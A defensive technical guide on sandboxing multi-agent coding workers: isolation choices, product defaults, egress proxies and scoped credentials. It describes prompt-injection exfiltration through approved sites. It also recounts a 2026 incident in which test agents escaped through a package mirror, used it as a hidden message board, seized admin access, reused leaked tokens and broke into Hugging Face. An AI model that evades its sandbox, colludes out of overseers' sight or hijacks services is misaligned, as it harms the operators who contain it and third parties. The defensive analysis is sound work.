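Sandlock is not designed to stop attacks on kernel flaws, leaks through side channels such as timing, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, or deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Its memory limit is also incomplete, because the supervisor counts only the memory a command requests through certain system calls. The authors consider this good enough for buggy code, but regard cgroups as stronger against code that is trying to exhaust the machine.

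### Are containers enough for code that a model wrote?

Containers and process sandboxes both share the host's kernel, so this dispute is really about whether a shared kernel is acceptable.

Wang and Zheng treat the kernel as trusted. They describe dangers from ordinary operations: a mistaken deletion, a package script that reads a login key, a connection to an attacker's server. A shared kernel can block all of these if the team writes the right rules. Anthropic similarly considers its process-level sandbox a significant improvement for many solo developers and CI jobs. OpenAI runs Codex's cloud service in containers.

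Docker popularized containers, but its product for coding agents runs each agent in a microVM. Docker assumes in *Isolation layers* that an agent has full administrator rights inside its environment and may be compromised. One flaw in a shared kernel would then expose everything else on the machine. Anthropic considers stronger isolation often worth its overhead when several customers share a machine or an agent processes untrusted content, and it runs its own cloud sessions in virtual machines. Even Wang and Zheng write that a microVM "remains the right answer" for hostile code from several tenants.

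The two sides mostly agree once they specify the attacker. They still differ over how likely a kernel attack is and what else is on the machine. An instruction hidden in a bug report can usually do harm with ordinary commands, so a kernel exploit would be extra work for the attacker. But a capable model can look for weak points itself, so the attacker may not have to supply every step. In controlled tests, frontier models have exploited weak container configurations.

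A microVM does not protect against every bad configuration. If the team mounts a developer's home folder in it, a worker can read the login keys there, just as it could in a container.

Start-up time matters less for microVMs if a team starts one per worker and runs all of that worker's commands in it. Start-up then takes an eighth of a second in total for each worker. On Wang and Zheng's machine, running 200 commands in a new Docker container each would add about 53 seconds of start-up time, and Sandlock would add about one second. MicroVMs still need memory, image management and a machine that supports virtualization.

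The shop's choice between a container and a microVM depends on where the workers run. An attacker who escapes from a container gains little if the rented machine holds only a copy of the repository and the team wipes it after each task. A microVM is worth the extra effort on a machine that also runs the live shop or other customers' work.

### What three products confine by default

The defaults in current products differ more than their descriptions suggest. The Codex column below gives the defaults documented in May 2026.

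| | Claude Code's sandbox | Codex on a developer's machine | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanism | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, a separate design on Windows | One microVM per agent |
| What runs inside | Shell commands and the programs they start | File edits, commands and the programs they start | The agent and the programs it starts |
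| Where it can write | Working folder, temporary folder | Working folder, temporary folders | The virtual machine and the current folder on the host |
| Network at the start | No approved addresses | Off | Addresses that a policy allows |

**Claude Code** has its sandbox off by default. On most plans, new sessions now use classifiers to approve actions, so with the default settings a model judges each action but the operating system enforces no boundary. Anthropic describes the classifier as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

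Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on. It does this when a required component is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may also try to rerun it outside. Depending on the mode, a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this, the harness blocks it, or the command runs without any check. A company that wants a firm boundary has to turn the sandbox on, set Claude Code to stop if the sandbox can't start, and disable retries outside the sandbox.

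Unless the user blocks access, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost every file on the computer, including files with credentials. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so Claude Code's built-in file tools, its hooks (commands it runs automatically at set points) and local tool servers (separate programs that offer the agent extra tools) run outside it. For this reason, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work.

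**Codex.** OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there. The "danger-full-access" mode removes the limits. On launch, Codex recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where a developer can undo a bad edit, and read-only for others. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer format that combines file and network rules in one named profile.

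Even in workspace-write mode, the folder that stores the repository's history stays read-only, so a worker can edit the checked-out code but can't commit without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code allows commits and blocks only the parts of that folder that could make other programs run something later. Both products protect their own settings files, since a command that changed them could loosen its own limits.

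**Docker Sandboxes.** This product has the strongest separation between kernels. Docker gives the agent administrator rights inside its virtual machine because the boundary is the hypervisor, not the user account. However, the usual start command shares the current folder with the agent, so the agent's edits immediately change the developer's real files unless the user chooses another mode. There are also smaller openings: a program in the sandbox can write text to the host's clipboard, and some tool servers run on the host.

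These designs also differ in where they put the harness. Claude Code's command sandbox leaves it outside, so the sandbox's limits don't apply to tools that the harness runs itself. Docker puts the whole agent inside, so the limits cover those tools too, but the harness then runs beside the code it is supposed to control. Managed Agents avoids both problems by keeping the harness outside and having it reach the sandbox only through tool calls, but this makes the service more complicated.

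### One sandbox per worker

A sandbox around the whole group protects the host, but not the workers from one another. In Claude Code, subagents share the main session's process and sandbox configuration. If the shop builds its workers this way, the reading worker gets whatever access the editing worker needs.

Wang and Zheng explain that a single set of limits is hard to get right because the greatest danger comes from combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, and a task often needs all three. Splitting the task lets a team give each stage only some of them. In Sandlock, each stage has its own rules and passes its output to the next through a pipe, a one-way channel. In their example, one stage reads a private file and the next converts the text to capital letters. An attacker who takes over the second stage can see the text passed to it but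 can't open the file.

Sandlock restricts what each stage can do but not what it writes into the pipe, so the false reports and laundered instructions described in the previous section still reach the next stage.

### Separate copies of the repository

Two workers that edit the same folder will overwrite each other's changes. Many teams avoid this with worktrees, a feature of the version-control program git that gives each worker a separate folder while keeping one shared history. To make commits possible, Anthropic's sandbox lets a command in a worktree write to most of that shared history. A worker could therefore delete or move another worker's branch by mistake without leaving its own sandbox.

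A separate clone avoids this. In Docker's clone mode, the virtual machine can read the host's repository but not change it, and the agent works on a private copy with its own branches. Nothing reaches the host's repository until the developer fetches the result. Docker recommends this mode when several agents work on one repository.

In clone mode, the agent can't change the original repository, but it can read every file in the repository's folder, including files that git ignores. Developers often keep passwords in a local settings file there, so the shop would have to move that file elsewhere first.

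### Shared files as hidden channels

Private clones do not help if the workers share something else. Cline's sorting job and release job ran separately but shared a cache. A package cache, a folder of build results or a mounted volume can connect the shop's workers in the same way. Even if the orchestrator accepts only fixed fields from the reading worker and the team has forbidden messages between workers, the reading and editing workers may both be able to write to one temporary folder. A hijacked reading worker can then leave a file there containing any text.

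Such a channel can do damage without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The file was not the agents' only connection, since they also had a group chat.

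Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. For the shop's package cache, a simpler rule would be enough. A separate job fills the cache, and the workers can only read it. This makes some builds slower, because workers can't reuse each other's results.

For some agents, Docker Sandboxes also shares a skills store with the host unless the user opts out. A team that runs workers with different levels of trust should check whether those workers share one store.

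### Runaway and orphaned workers

A worker can also harm others by using too many resources. An endless loop in the testing worker's code could use up the machine's memory and crash the editing worker, even if neither can read the other's files. A cgroup memory limit or a virtual machine's fixed memory can prevent this.

However, limits on each worker do not cap the group's total use. If an orchestrator starts twenty workers that may each use 4 GB, together they can use up to 80 GB. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend caps on the number of agents running at once, their calls to outside services and their total use of resources. The platform should set these caps, since an orchestrator that has gone wrong may be the one starting the workers.

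Stopping the orchestrator doesn't necessarily stop its workers. If a developer sees the shop's agents rewriting the wrong part of the checkout and closes the orchestrator, the editing worker may carry on, because it has its own loop and sandbox. If the developer then starts again with a better instruction, two workers could be changing the same code, with nobody watching the first.

Reid and colleagues propose that an orchestrator signal all its workers to stop when it shuts down, and that every worker have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. An orchestrator that crashes can't send the signal. The timer should run outside the sandbox, where the worker's code can't cancel it.

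In Managed Agents, a new harness can take over from one that has failed, but this only helps if the work still exists by then. A limit of a few seconds would destroy that work, while a limit of a day would let a lost worker run overnight. One compromise is a lease, which keeps a sandbox alive only if a working orchestrator renews it every few minutes.

When the lease runs out, the platform should stop the whole sandbox, not just the agent's loop, because a command may have left other programs running in the background. Stopping the sandbox won't stop a job that the worker has already started on another system.

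### A worker that needs to build containers

Suppose the shop's software runs in containers. To test a change properly, the testing worker has to build a new container image and start it with a test database. On an ordinary machine, a developer does this by sending requests to the Docker Engine, a background service that manages containers. The service has broad control over the host and receives requests through a socket, a local connection point.

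A sandbox normally blocks that socket, so the build fails. Allowing access to the socket would let the worker use the containers its task requires, but Anthropic warns that this effectively amounts to giving it access to the host. The worker's own process stays inside the sandbox, but the service is outside it and isn't bound by its file and network rules. As in Hardy's confused deputy, the service acts on the worker's requests with its own much greater privileges.

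Claude Code can also exempt chosen commands from its sandbox, and Anthropic suggests this for Docker. Even a narrow exemption relies on the command's text, but the exempt command also reads a configuration file that lists which containers to start and which folders to include. If that file is in the workspace, the worker can edit it and then run the approved command with the developer's full access. A person who approves the command would have to read the file each time to catch such an edit.

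Docker gives each worker its own container service, a Docker Engine that runs inside the worker's microVM and receives its requests instead of the host. The worker can build images and start a test database, and even if it misuses the engine, the containers it creates stay within the virtual machine. A hijacked worker that takes full control of the engine gains little, because it already had administrator rights inside the machine.

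The one exception is a local tool server that runs on the host. If it starts a container, it uses the host's Docker Engine, so a team could reopen the same route by giving the worker such a server.

A new virtual machine also slows builds, because it starts without the image layers from earlier builds and the worker has to download or rebuild them. Connecting all the workers to one image cache would speed up the builds but let one worker's output end up in another's container. A team that can't run microVMs can instead give the agent no access to the container service. The worker then proposes its change, and a separate CI job builds the image on a disposable machine and returns the test results.

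## Network access: what an isolated agent can still reach

Egress is traffic that leaves a system, and egress control limits the connections a sandbox can open to the outside. The strictest rule allows none. More often, teams use an egress allowlist, which names the destinations a sandbox may contact and blocks all others.

Limits on files and limits on the network each fail without the other. Suppose the shop's editing worker runs in a microVM that contains only a copy of the repository but can open any connection. An instruction in a bug report could make the worker upload the shop's private code to a stranger's server, or search the company's network for a service that requires no password. The hypervisor would work correctly throughout. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, a post for the cloud company Vercel, notes that code in this position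 does not need to escape from its virtual machine.

A worker with no network access can still reach the network indirectly if it can write anywhere in a developer's home folder. It can add a line to a script that the developer's terminal runs at start-up, and that line will run outside the sandbox with the developer's network access.

### One request through a proxy

A proxy makes connections on behalf of other programs. For egress control it has to run outside the sandbox, where the worker's code can't change it or switch it off. If the editing worker wants a page of the payment company's documentation, the request goes through these steps:

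1. The request leaves the sandbox by the only available route. In one setup that Anthropic describes, the container has no network at all, just a socket that leads to a proxy on the host. Some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, and in this setup they simply fail. Vercel's host instead redirects every outgoing connection to its firewall, so the worker's software needs no settings.
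2. A resolver translates the site's name into a numerical address. The resolver has to apply the allowlist too. It normally passes unfamiliar names on to servers elsewhere, and a made-up name can contain data.
3. The proxy checks the destination. Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS, but the opening message usually contains the site's name in readable form. The proxy compares that name with the allowlist and can also refuse certain numerical addresses, such as those of the company's internal network.
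4. The proxy may decrypt the request. For most approved sites it passes the encrypted traffic along unread. To read it, the proxy has to stand in for the site: it presents its own certificate, which the team has told the sandbox to trust, then checks the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. It can also add a password or key at this point, so that the worker never holds one.
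5. The proxy writes a log entry. Without decryption, the entry can give the site, the time and the amount of data. With decryption, it can also give the exact page and what the worker sent.

Network rules need to cover more than web traffic. Docker sends all TCP connections, which carry most web traffic, through a proxy on the host. It turns off UDP, a simpler protocol, by default. It also blocks the messages that network diagnostic tools use and prevents sandboxes from contacting one another directly. Tuttle lists paths that other designs have overlooked, including an empty allowlist that the software treated as permission for everything and a site name that two components interpreted differently.

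An allowlist also covers only connections that start in the sandbox. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox security* distinguishes between tool servers that connect from the developer's environment and remote ones that connect from OpenAI's service. If a remote tool can fetch web pages, a worker can use it to read sites that the sandbox's allowlist excludes.

### No network, a list of sites, or a check on each request

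A web request has a method, such as GET to read data or POST to submit it, and a path, which identifies a page or record on the site. A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply rules to both.

| Control | What it can check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing to check, because every connection fails | Data in the worker's answer, its diff or a shared file |
| Domain allowlist | The site's name and numerical address | Any content, under any account, on an approved site |
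| Proxy that checks methods and paths | The whole request | Data inside a permitted request; whatever the site does with it afterwards |

Most of the shop's workers can do without a network. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, it calls the model and fetches the bug report itself, so the reading worker needs no connections. The editing worker rarely needs any, but the testing worker needs network access to install packages.

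A domain allowlist is much weaker than it looks when an approved site lets the public store content there. If the list includes the site that hosts the shop's repository, an attacker could file a bug report containing a login token for their own account on that site and an instruction to upload the code to it. The agent would connect only to approved domains and would not need the shop's credentials. The model provider can pose the same problem. Its domain has to be on the list if the harness runs inside the sandbox, and if the provider stores files for its customers, the attacker may have an account there to receive the code.

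According to Vercel's documentation, its firewall checks the site name in a connection's opening message but, for ordinary approved sites, can't read the name inside the encrypted request. If the two names differ and one hosting company serves both sites, the request may reach the one that isn't on the approved list.

A proxy that checks methods and paths could stop the upload by accepting only GET requests for the shop's own repository and replacing any token the worker supplies. The team would have to install the proxy's certificate in every sandbox, work out which paths each task needs and protect the proxy, since it can read all the traffic passing through it. Read-only access can still leak data because the worker chooses the path. A request for a page that doesn't exist can include a sentence in its path, and anyone with access to the site's logs can read it. This leak is serious if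 the attacker runs the site, but minor on a large public site.

Tuttle also recommends changing the rules during a task, for example by allowing package downloads during setup and cutting the connection before generated code runs. This would suit the testing worker, but it doesn't help against malicious install scripts, which run while the connection is open.

### A destination and its reach

Each destination on an allowlist is a program with its own connections, privileges and bugs, and its reach includes everything it can contact or change. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that teams usually judge an entry by what data could leave through it and overlook what an agent would gain by taking over the service itself.

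The shop supplies the testing worker's packages through a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of public packages and downloads any it lacks. The worker's allowlist therefore has only one entry, the mirror, instead of entries for the public registries where programmers publish packages. But the mirror itself can connect to much more of the network than the worker can directly.

| What the mirror has | Why it has it | What a worker might do with it |
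|---|---|---|
| An internet connection | To download missing packages | Contact sites that aren't on its own list |
| Storage that all users share | To download each package only once | Leave messages for other workers, or replace a package that the deployment job will install |
| Administrator functions | So that staff can add users and registries | Create an account with more power |
| A place on the company network | So that build machines can find it | Contact internal services |

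If the mirror fetches any address that a user gives it, the worker can use its internet connection without breaking into the mirror. This is server-side request forgery, another example of the confused deputy problem, because the worker chooses where the mirror uses its authority to connect.

One of the four countermeasures GitLab recommends is to block the mirror's administrative paths. A build only downloads files, so a filter in front of the mirror can refuse requests to change settings, manage users or renew login tokens. The filter blocks only the paths that someone thought to list, and the download function can also have flaws.

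Restricting the mirror's connections is probably the most valuable of the four, because it doesn't depend on the mirror's software being correct. If a firewall lets the mirror contact only the registries it serves, a worker that takes control of the mirror still can't reach the rest of the internet. The firewall has to be a separate system, since an intruder with administrator rights could change settings on the mirror itself. Some risk remains because anyone can publish on a public registry.

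GitLab also advises teams to treat the mirror as if it were exposed to the internet. Outsiders can't connect to the shop's mirror directly, but the testing worker runs packages that outsiders wrote, and code in those packages could reach it. The team should therefore install security updates quickly and give each worker its own account with narrow permissions.

The remaining measure is to alert on unusual traffic. This is easier for a package mirror than for most services because normal use varies little, with short connections, small downloads and few errors. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist and any use of an administrative path.

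A stricter design treats the mirror like the shop's package cache, which a separate job fills and workers can only read. The mirror then needs no internet connection, but a worker that needs a new package has to request it and wait.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped through a package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, describes the intended boundary. Each agent worked in its own container with no direct internet access. It installed packages from an internal mirror running Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a controlled cache.

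The escape happened during ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to build working attacks on flawed software. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block such work in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards, and an internal research model that carried out most of the attack.

The mirror had been failing as a boundary since May.

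| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | Tried to get missing files through the mirror; left notes there for other agents | No response reported |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror | One team noticed the messages and some forbidden connections |
| June 26 – July 4 | Gained administrator control of the mirror, then overloaded it | An alert on June 27 led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
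| July 5–7 | Made three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror | Took the mirror offline, rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet through a new flaw; started a new message board; found leaked logins | No response reported |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response reported |
| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research cluster | Responded to an alert, stopped the test and traced the attack |

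The repairs of early July show the limits of blocking known bad paths. OpenAI closed the route to administrator rights and withdrew the account the agents had shared. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. The rebuilt mirror still had an outside connection they could use.

On July 9, one agent took control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. Although the sandbox's isolation had failed, OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked the direct connection. Those controls did not block the mirror, so the agent went through it instead.

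On May 26, in an episode OpenAI considers unrelated to the July attack, agents using the web cache found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used the tokens to create a repository and then set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers. One agent ran a Google search through the relay. A rule that allowed reading from Hugging Face but blocked submitting data to it would have prevented the agents from creating the relay.

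### A message board among isolated agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined how the agents worked together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

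The package mirror did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could notice what others were downloading. The agents then wrote messages in the names of folders on the mirror. This required no more permission than installing a package, so blocking administrative functions would not have prevented it. A read-only mirror that OpenAI had filled in advance probably would have.

Agents used the board to divide up work, share techniques and pass on stolen logins. When one agent found 14 valid Hugging Face tokens on July 10, it posted them for the others. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

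Many of these agents had tasks they couldn't complete. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them.

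The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. This was so much text that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also know that a small part of the communication is missing from their data.

Once outside, the agents used a customer's application on the cloud service Modal as a base. They published malicious datasets on Hugging Face, whose servers processed them and ran the agents' code. The agents ran commands on 41 processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

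### Detection and repairs

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack when it published the disclosure on July 16.

OpenAI's alert came on July 19, after agents made unusual use of internal accounts connected with the mirror. The next day, staff found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were looking at the same attack. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents first got through the rebuilt mirror.

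OpenAI at first cut off all outbound traffic from the affected research environment. It also removed the mirror from that environment and required every workload there to run in a microVM. In its new design, high-risk workloads cannot reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cache of web content. One set of network rules applies at the sandbox and an independent set applies around the whole cluster, so a workload should not be able to get out if only one set fails. Technical controls are also meant to prevent a compromised service from changing these rules.

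The company also now uses automated monitors that examine agents' reasoning and actions and can summon staff at any hour. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after the fact and about its own product. The rules for responding to an alarm may matter as much. On June 27, staff had already discovered that agents were using the mirror as a message board and a route into the network, but they let the test continue. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

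Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and began replacing its credentials more widely. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

### A leak through an approved server

An agent may be able to leak data through an approved server without taking it over. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported on October 13 that the security company AIR had found a way around the allowlist in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. An agent could exploit the way an approved server handles digital certificates to make that server pass data to an attacker. The sandbox itself would contact only the approved server, so its firewall would not flag the traffic.

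AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that the flaw appeared to be longstanding and that AIR had found no sign of exploitation but couldn't rule it out. According to Hoffman, Vercel said it needed time to develop a patch and didn't yet know how to do it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the public account came from AIR, which sells security products.

Vercel had taken this boundary seriously. Tuttle had warned two months earlier that untrusted code needs only one network path that the designers overlooked, and Vercel had invited hackers to attack the sandbox in a $1 million challenge. Until a patch exists, customers can reduce the exposure by approving fewer servers and by cutting off network access while untrusted code runs.

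### How much applies to ordinary coding agents

The July agents lacked the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products, and some had far more time to reason than customers can buy. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. Part of that training took place while agents could use the first message board, so the model may have learned the habit there.

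OpenAI later measured how often models attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the instructions and harness from its commercial products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The company calls these experiments preliminary and gives no absolute rates, so we can't tell from them how often a customer's agent would try this. But they suggest that the July rate is a poor estimate of how often the shop's workers would.

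The events of May are harder to dismiss because neither agent was taking a hacking test. The agent that first tried to get out through the mirror was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that wrote the first note to other agents needed a protein database file. Each was looking for another way to get something its task required, which is a common situation in programming. However, these models were still in training, so they too lacked the safeguards of a finished product.

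The evidence about the mirror applies more directly, because the mirror's flaws, shared storage and outside connection did not depend on the model's motives. A poisoned package in the testing worker's sandbox could use the same weaknesses, and GitLab points out that machines running CI jobs have the same structure. An attacker would still have to find a flaw. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, concludes that the best models without guardrails will find one if it exists. One incident can't establish that, but it is enough reason not to rely on a mirror's obscurity for protection.

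The shop should therefore restrict its mirror's outside connections even if it trusts its model. It should also give workers an acceptable way to stop. If the testing worker needs a package the mirror doesn't have, it should be able to report "package missing" and end the task without losing credit for leaving it unfinished. A developer can then decide whether to add the package.

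## Scoped credentials: limiting what an agent is authorized to do

Credentials determine what a worker can do on the services that network rules let it reach. The shop's editing worker has to contact the site that hosts the company's code. With each request it sends a token, a string of characters that shows it has permission. A token might let the worker do as little as read one repository or as much as delete forty.

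A credential's scope is the set of resources and operations it is valid for. Its lifetime, its intended recipient and the person it acts for also matter. The table compares a token that the shop's team might have created during its one-afternoon setup with one made for fixing a single bug.

| Property | Token from the afternoon setup | Token for one bug |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | All 40 company repositories | The checkout repository |
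| Operation | Anything the senior developer can do | Read code and push changes to a branch |
| Lifetime | 90 days | One hour |
| Intended recipient | Any service that accepts company logins | The code-hosting site |
| Acts for | The senior developer, whoever assigned the work | The developer who assigned the bug |

Naming a token's recipient matters because an attacker who controls one service can take the tokens it receives and use them at any other service that accepts them.

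None of these properties describes the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, points out that a scope such as "email.send" lets an agent send email but doesn't specify to whom or about what. The survey also distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether to allow it. A valid token shows that a request came from a known agent, but not that the developer's task called for it.

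### Exposure in repository-hours

A rough measure of a token's exposure is the number of repositories it covers multiplied by the number of hours it is valid. The token from the afternoon setup covers 40 repositories for 90 days, which is 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours. The token for one bug covers one repository for one hour, or one repository-hour. Covering fewer repositories reduces exposure by a factor of 40, and the shorter lifetime reduces it by a factor of 2,160.

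A token's scope and lifetime mainly determine how much damage a leak could do. Someone who finds a 90-day token in a log file a month after it was issued can still use it to open every repository it covers, whereas a one-hour token would already have expired.

Within that hour, a hijacked editing worker can still copy the whole checkout repository, delete other developers' unmerged branches or push code that records card numbers, just as it could with a 90-day token. Most of this takes seconds. Some tasks last longer than an hour, and if the harness renews the token automatically, a hijacked worker keeps its access for as long as it runs. The harness should therefore renew tokens only while the orchestrator is renewing the worker's lease on its sandbox, so that an orphaned worker loses its access within the hour.

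### Holding a secret and being able to use it

Most tokens work for anyone who has a copy, so a worker that can read one can also steal it. Some tokens, however, require the sender to prove that it also controls a separate key, which makes a copy of the token useless on its own.

A worker can also use a secret without holding it. Lee's *Sandboxing coding agents* describes a setup in which his agents sign their changes with a private key that never enters the sandbox. A small program on his computer, called an SSH agent although it contains no model, keeps the key and produces signatures on request. An AI agent in the sandbox can request any number of signatures while the connection is open, but it can't obtain the key itself.

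OpenAI warns that a secret placed in the sandbox is exposed to the agent's code, even if it came from a secrets manager, a protected store for passwords and keys. When a key has to be inside the sandbox, the company tightly limits what it authorizes. The key in OpenAI's own sandboxes only lets them connect to its service.

### How programs obtain short-lived credentials

A program has to prove what it is before it can get a credential, but proving this seems to require a credential. Surapani and colleagues address this by separating a bootstrap identity, which only shows which program is asking, from the authority to act, which the system grants after checking the request. Three common mechanisms implement this separation in different ways.

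**Repository tokens.** On GitHub, a team can register an app, which is an identity for software, and install it on chosen repositories. The harness keeps the app's private key outside the sandbox.

1. When a task starts, the harness signs a short statement with the private key and asks GitHub for a token.
2. The request lists repositories and permissions. According to fnox's *GitHub App*, a page from the documentation of a secrets tool, these permissions can only narrow what the installation already has.
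3. GitHub issues the token. If the request names no repositories, the token covers every one the installation can access, as GitHub REST API Client's *GitHub.Apps* documents.
4. The token expires after an hour. Fnox has a duration setting, but it doesn't shorten the token's life.

The default in step 3 is easy to miss. If a team installs its app on 40 repositories and forgets to include the list, it gets short-lived tokens that cover all 40.

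**Workload identity.** The app's private key is itself a long-lived secret. Workload identity avoids storing one, because the platform that runs a job vouches for it. It often uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed statements about identity. Suppose the shop's test job needs product images from a cloud storage service:

1. The platform gives the running job a signed statement that names the repository, the branch, the intended recipient and an expiry time.
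2. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature, confirms that it is the intended recipient and compares the other details with a rule the team has set, such as "only jobs from the checkout repository".
4. If everything matches, the provider returns a temporary credential for the image folder.

Security depends mostly on the rule in step 3. If that rule accepts any job from the company, a compromised job in a forgotten repository can get the same access. Surapani and colleagues add that workload identity shows which program is running but not which user or task it is working for.

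**Token exchange.** OAuth is a standard that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an extension for trading one token for another. In the shop it could work like this:

1. The developer signs in, and the company's authorization server, which issues tokens, creates one for the developer.
2. The editing worker's harness sends this to the server as the subject token, which identifies the person the new token will act for. It adds an actor token to identify itself.
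3. The harness also states the recipient and the access it wants. The server checks the request against the company's policy and issues a new token.
4. The code-hosting site checks the new token's recipient, expiry time and scope before it accepts a push.

*RFC 8693* (martinuke0, 2026), a blogger's explanation of the standard, stresses the difference between impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the developer, so the code-hosting site can't tell the worker's actions from the developer's, while with delegation it names both the developer and the worker. In either case, the new token grants less access than the old one only if the server's policy restricts it.

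### A proxy that adds the secret outside the sandbox

A short-lived token in the sandbox is still there to steal. A credential proxy keeps it outside. Anthropic uses one for git in the hosted version of Claude Code. Applied to the shop's editing worker, a push goes through these steps:

1. The worker runs an ordinary git command. The git program in the sandbox presents a credential made for the proxy, not for GitHub.
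2. The proxy verifies this credential and inspects the request, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the branch set for this session.
3. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
4. GitHub applies the token's own limits, and the proxy passes the reply back.

GitHub's tokens limit access by repository and type of permission but not by branch, so the branch check adds a restriction that the token can't. The proxy also lets a team cut off a worker's access immediately instead of waiting for a token to expire.

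| What a hijacked worker tries | Result with the proxy |
|---|---|
| Copy the GitHub token for use next week | Fails, because the token is never in the sandbox |
| Push to the main branch | Fails if the proxy checks the branch |
| Go on pushing after the task ends | Fails if the proxy closes the session |
| Push harmful code to its own branch | Succeeds |
| Read everything the token permits during the task | Succeeds unless the proxy checks each read |

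The proxy prevents credentials from being stolen and reused later, but a hijacked worker can still misuse them through the proxy while the task runs. GitHub can't distinguish a hijacked worker's push from a correct one.

A poorly configured proxy can also become a confused deputy. If it adds a company-wide token to every GitHub request, the worker can use all of that token's permissions without seeing the token. The team should give the proxy a narrow token too, and protect the proxy itself, since an attacker who takes it over gets the secrets of every worker it serves.

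### The delegation rule

When an orchestrator hands work to a worker, the worker's authority should stay within this limit:

authority(worker) ⊆ authority(user) ∩ authority(orchestrator) ∩ needs(task)

The symbol ∩ means only what all three sets have in common, and ⊆ means the worker may have less than that but never more. Suppose the developer can change twelve repositories, the orchestrator can change five of those and some others, and the bug involves one of those five. The worker can change at most that one. If the bug is in the payroll code, which the developer can't change, the worker can't change it either, even if the orchestrator could. Without the developer's authority in the formula, anyone who can give the orchestrator a task could use its permissions.

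The sets have to contain pairs of an operation and a resource. Suppose the developer may change the checkout code and read the payment code, while the orchestrator may read the checkout code and change the payment code. Both may read both repositories, but there is no repository that both may change. A system that compared repositories and operations separately would find that the developer and the orchestrator share all of them, and would let the worker change both repositories. For a similar reason, a worker that changes one GitHub repository and reads another needs two tokens, because a token's permissions apply to every repository it lists.

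It isn't always obvious who the user is. When a public bug report starts a job automatically, as in the Cline case, the cautious choice is to treat the stranger who filed the report as the user. That person has almost no authority, so the job should have almost none. A team that counts the engineer who set up the job as the user will give the job far more authority under the same formula.

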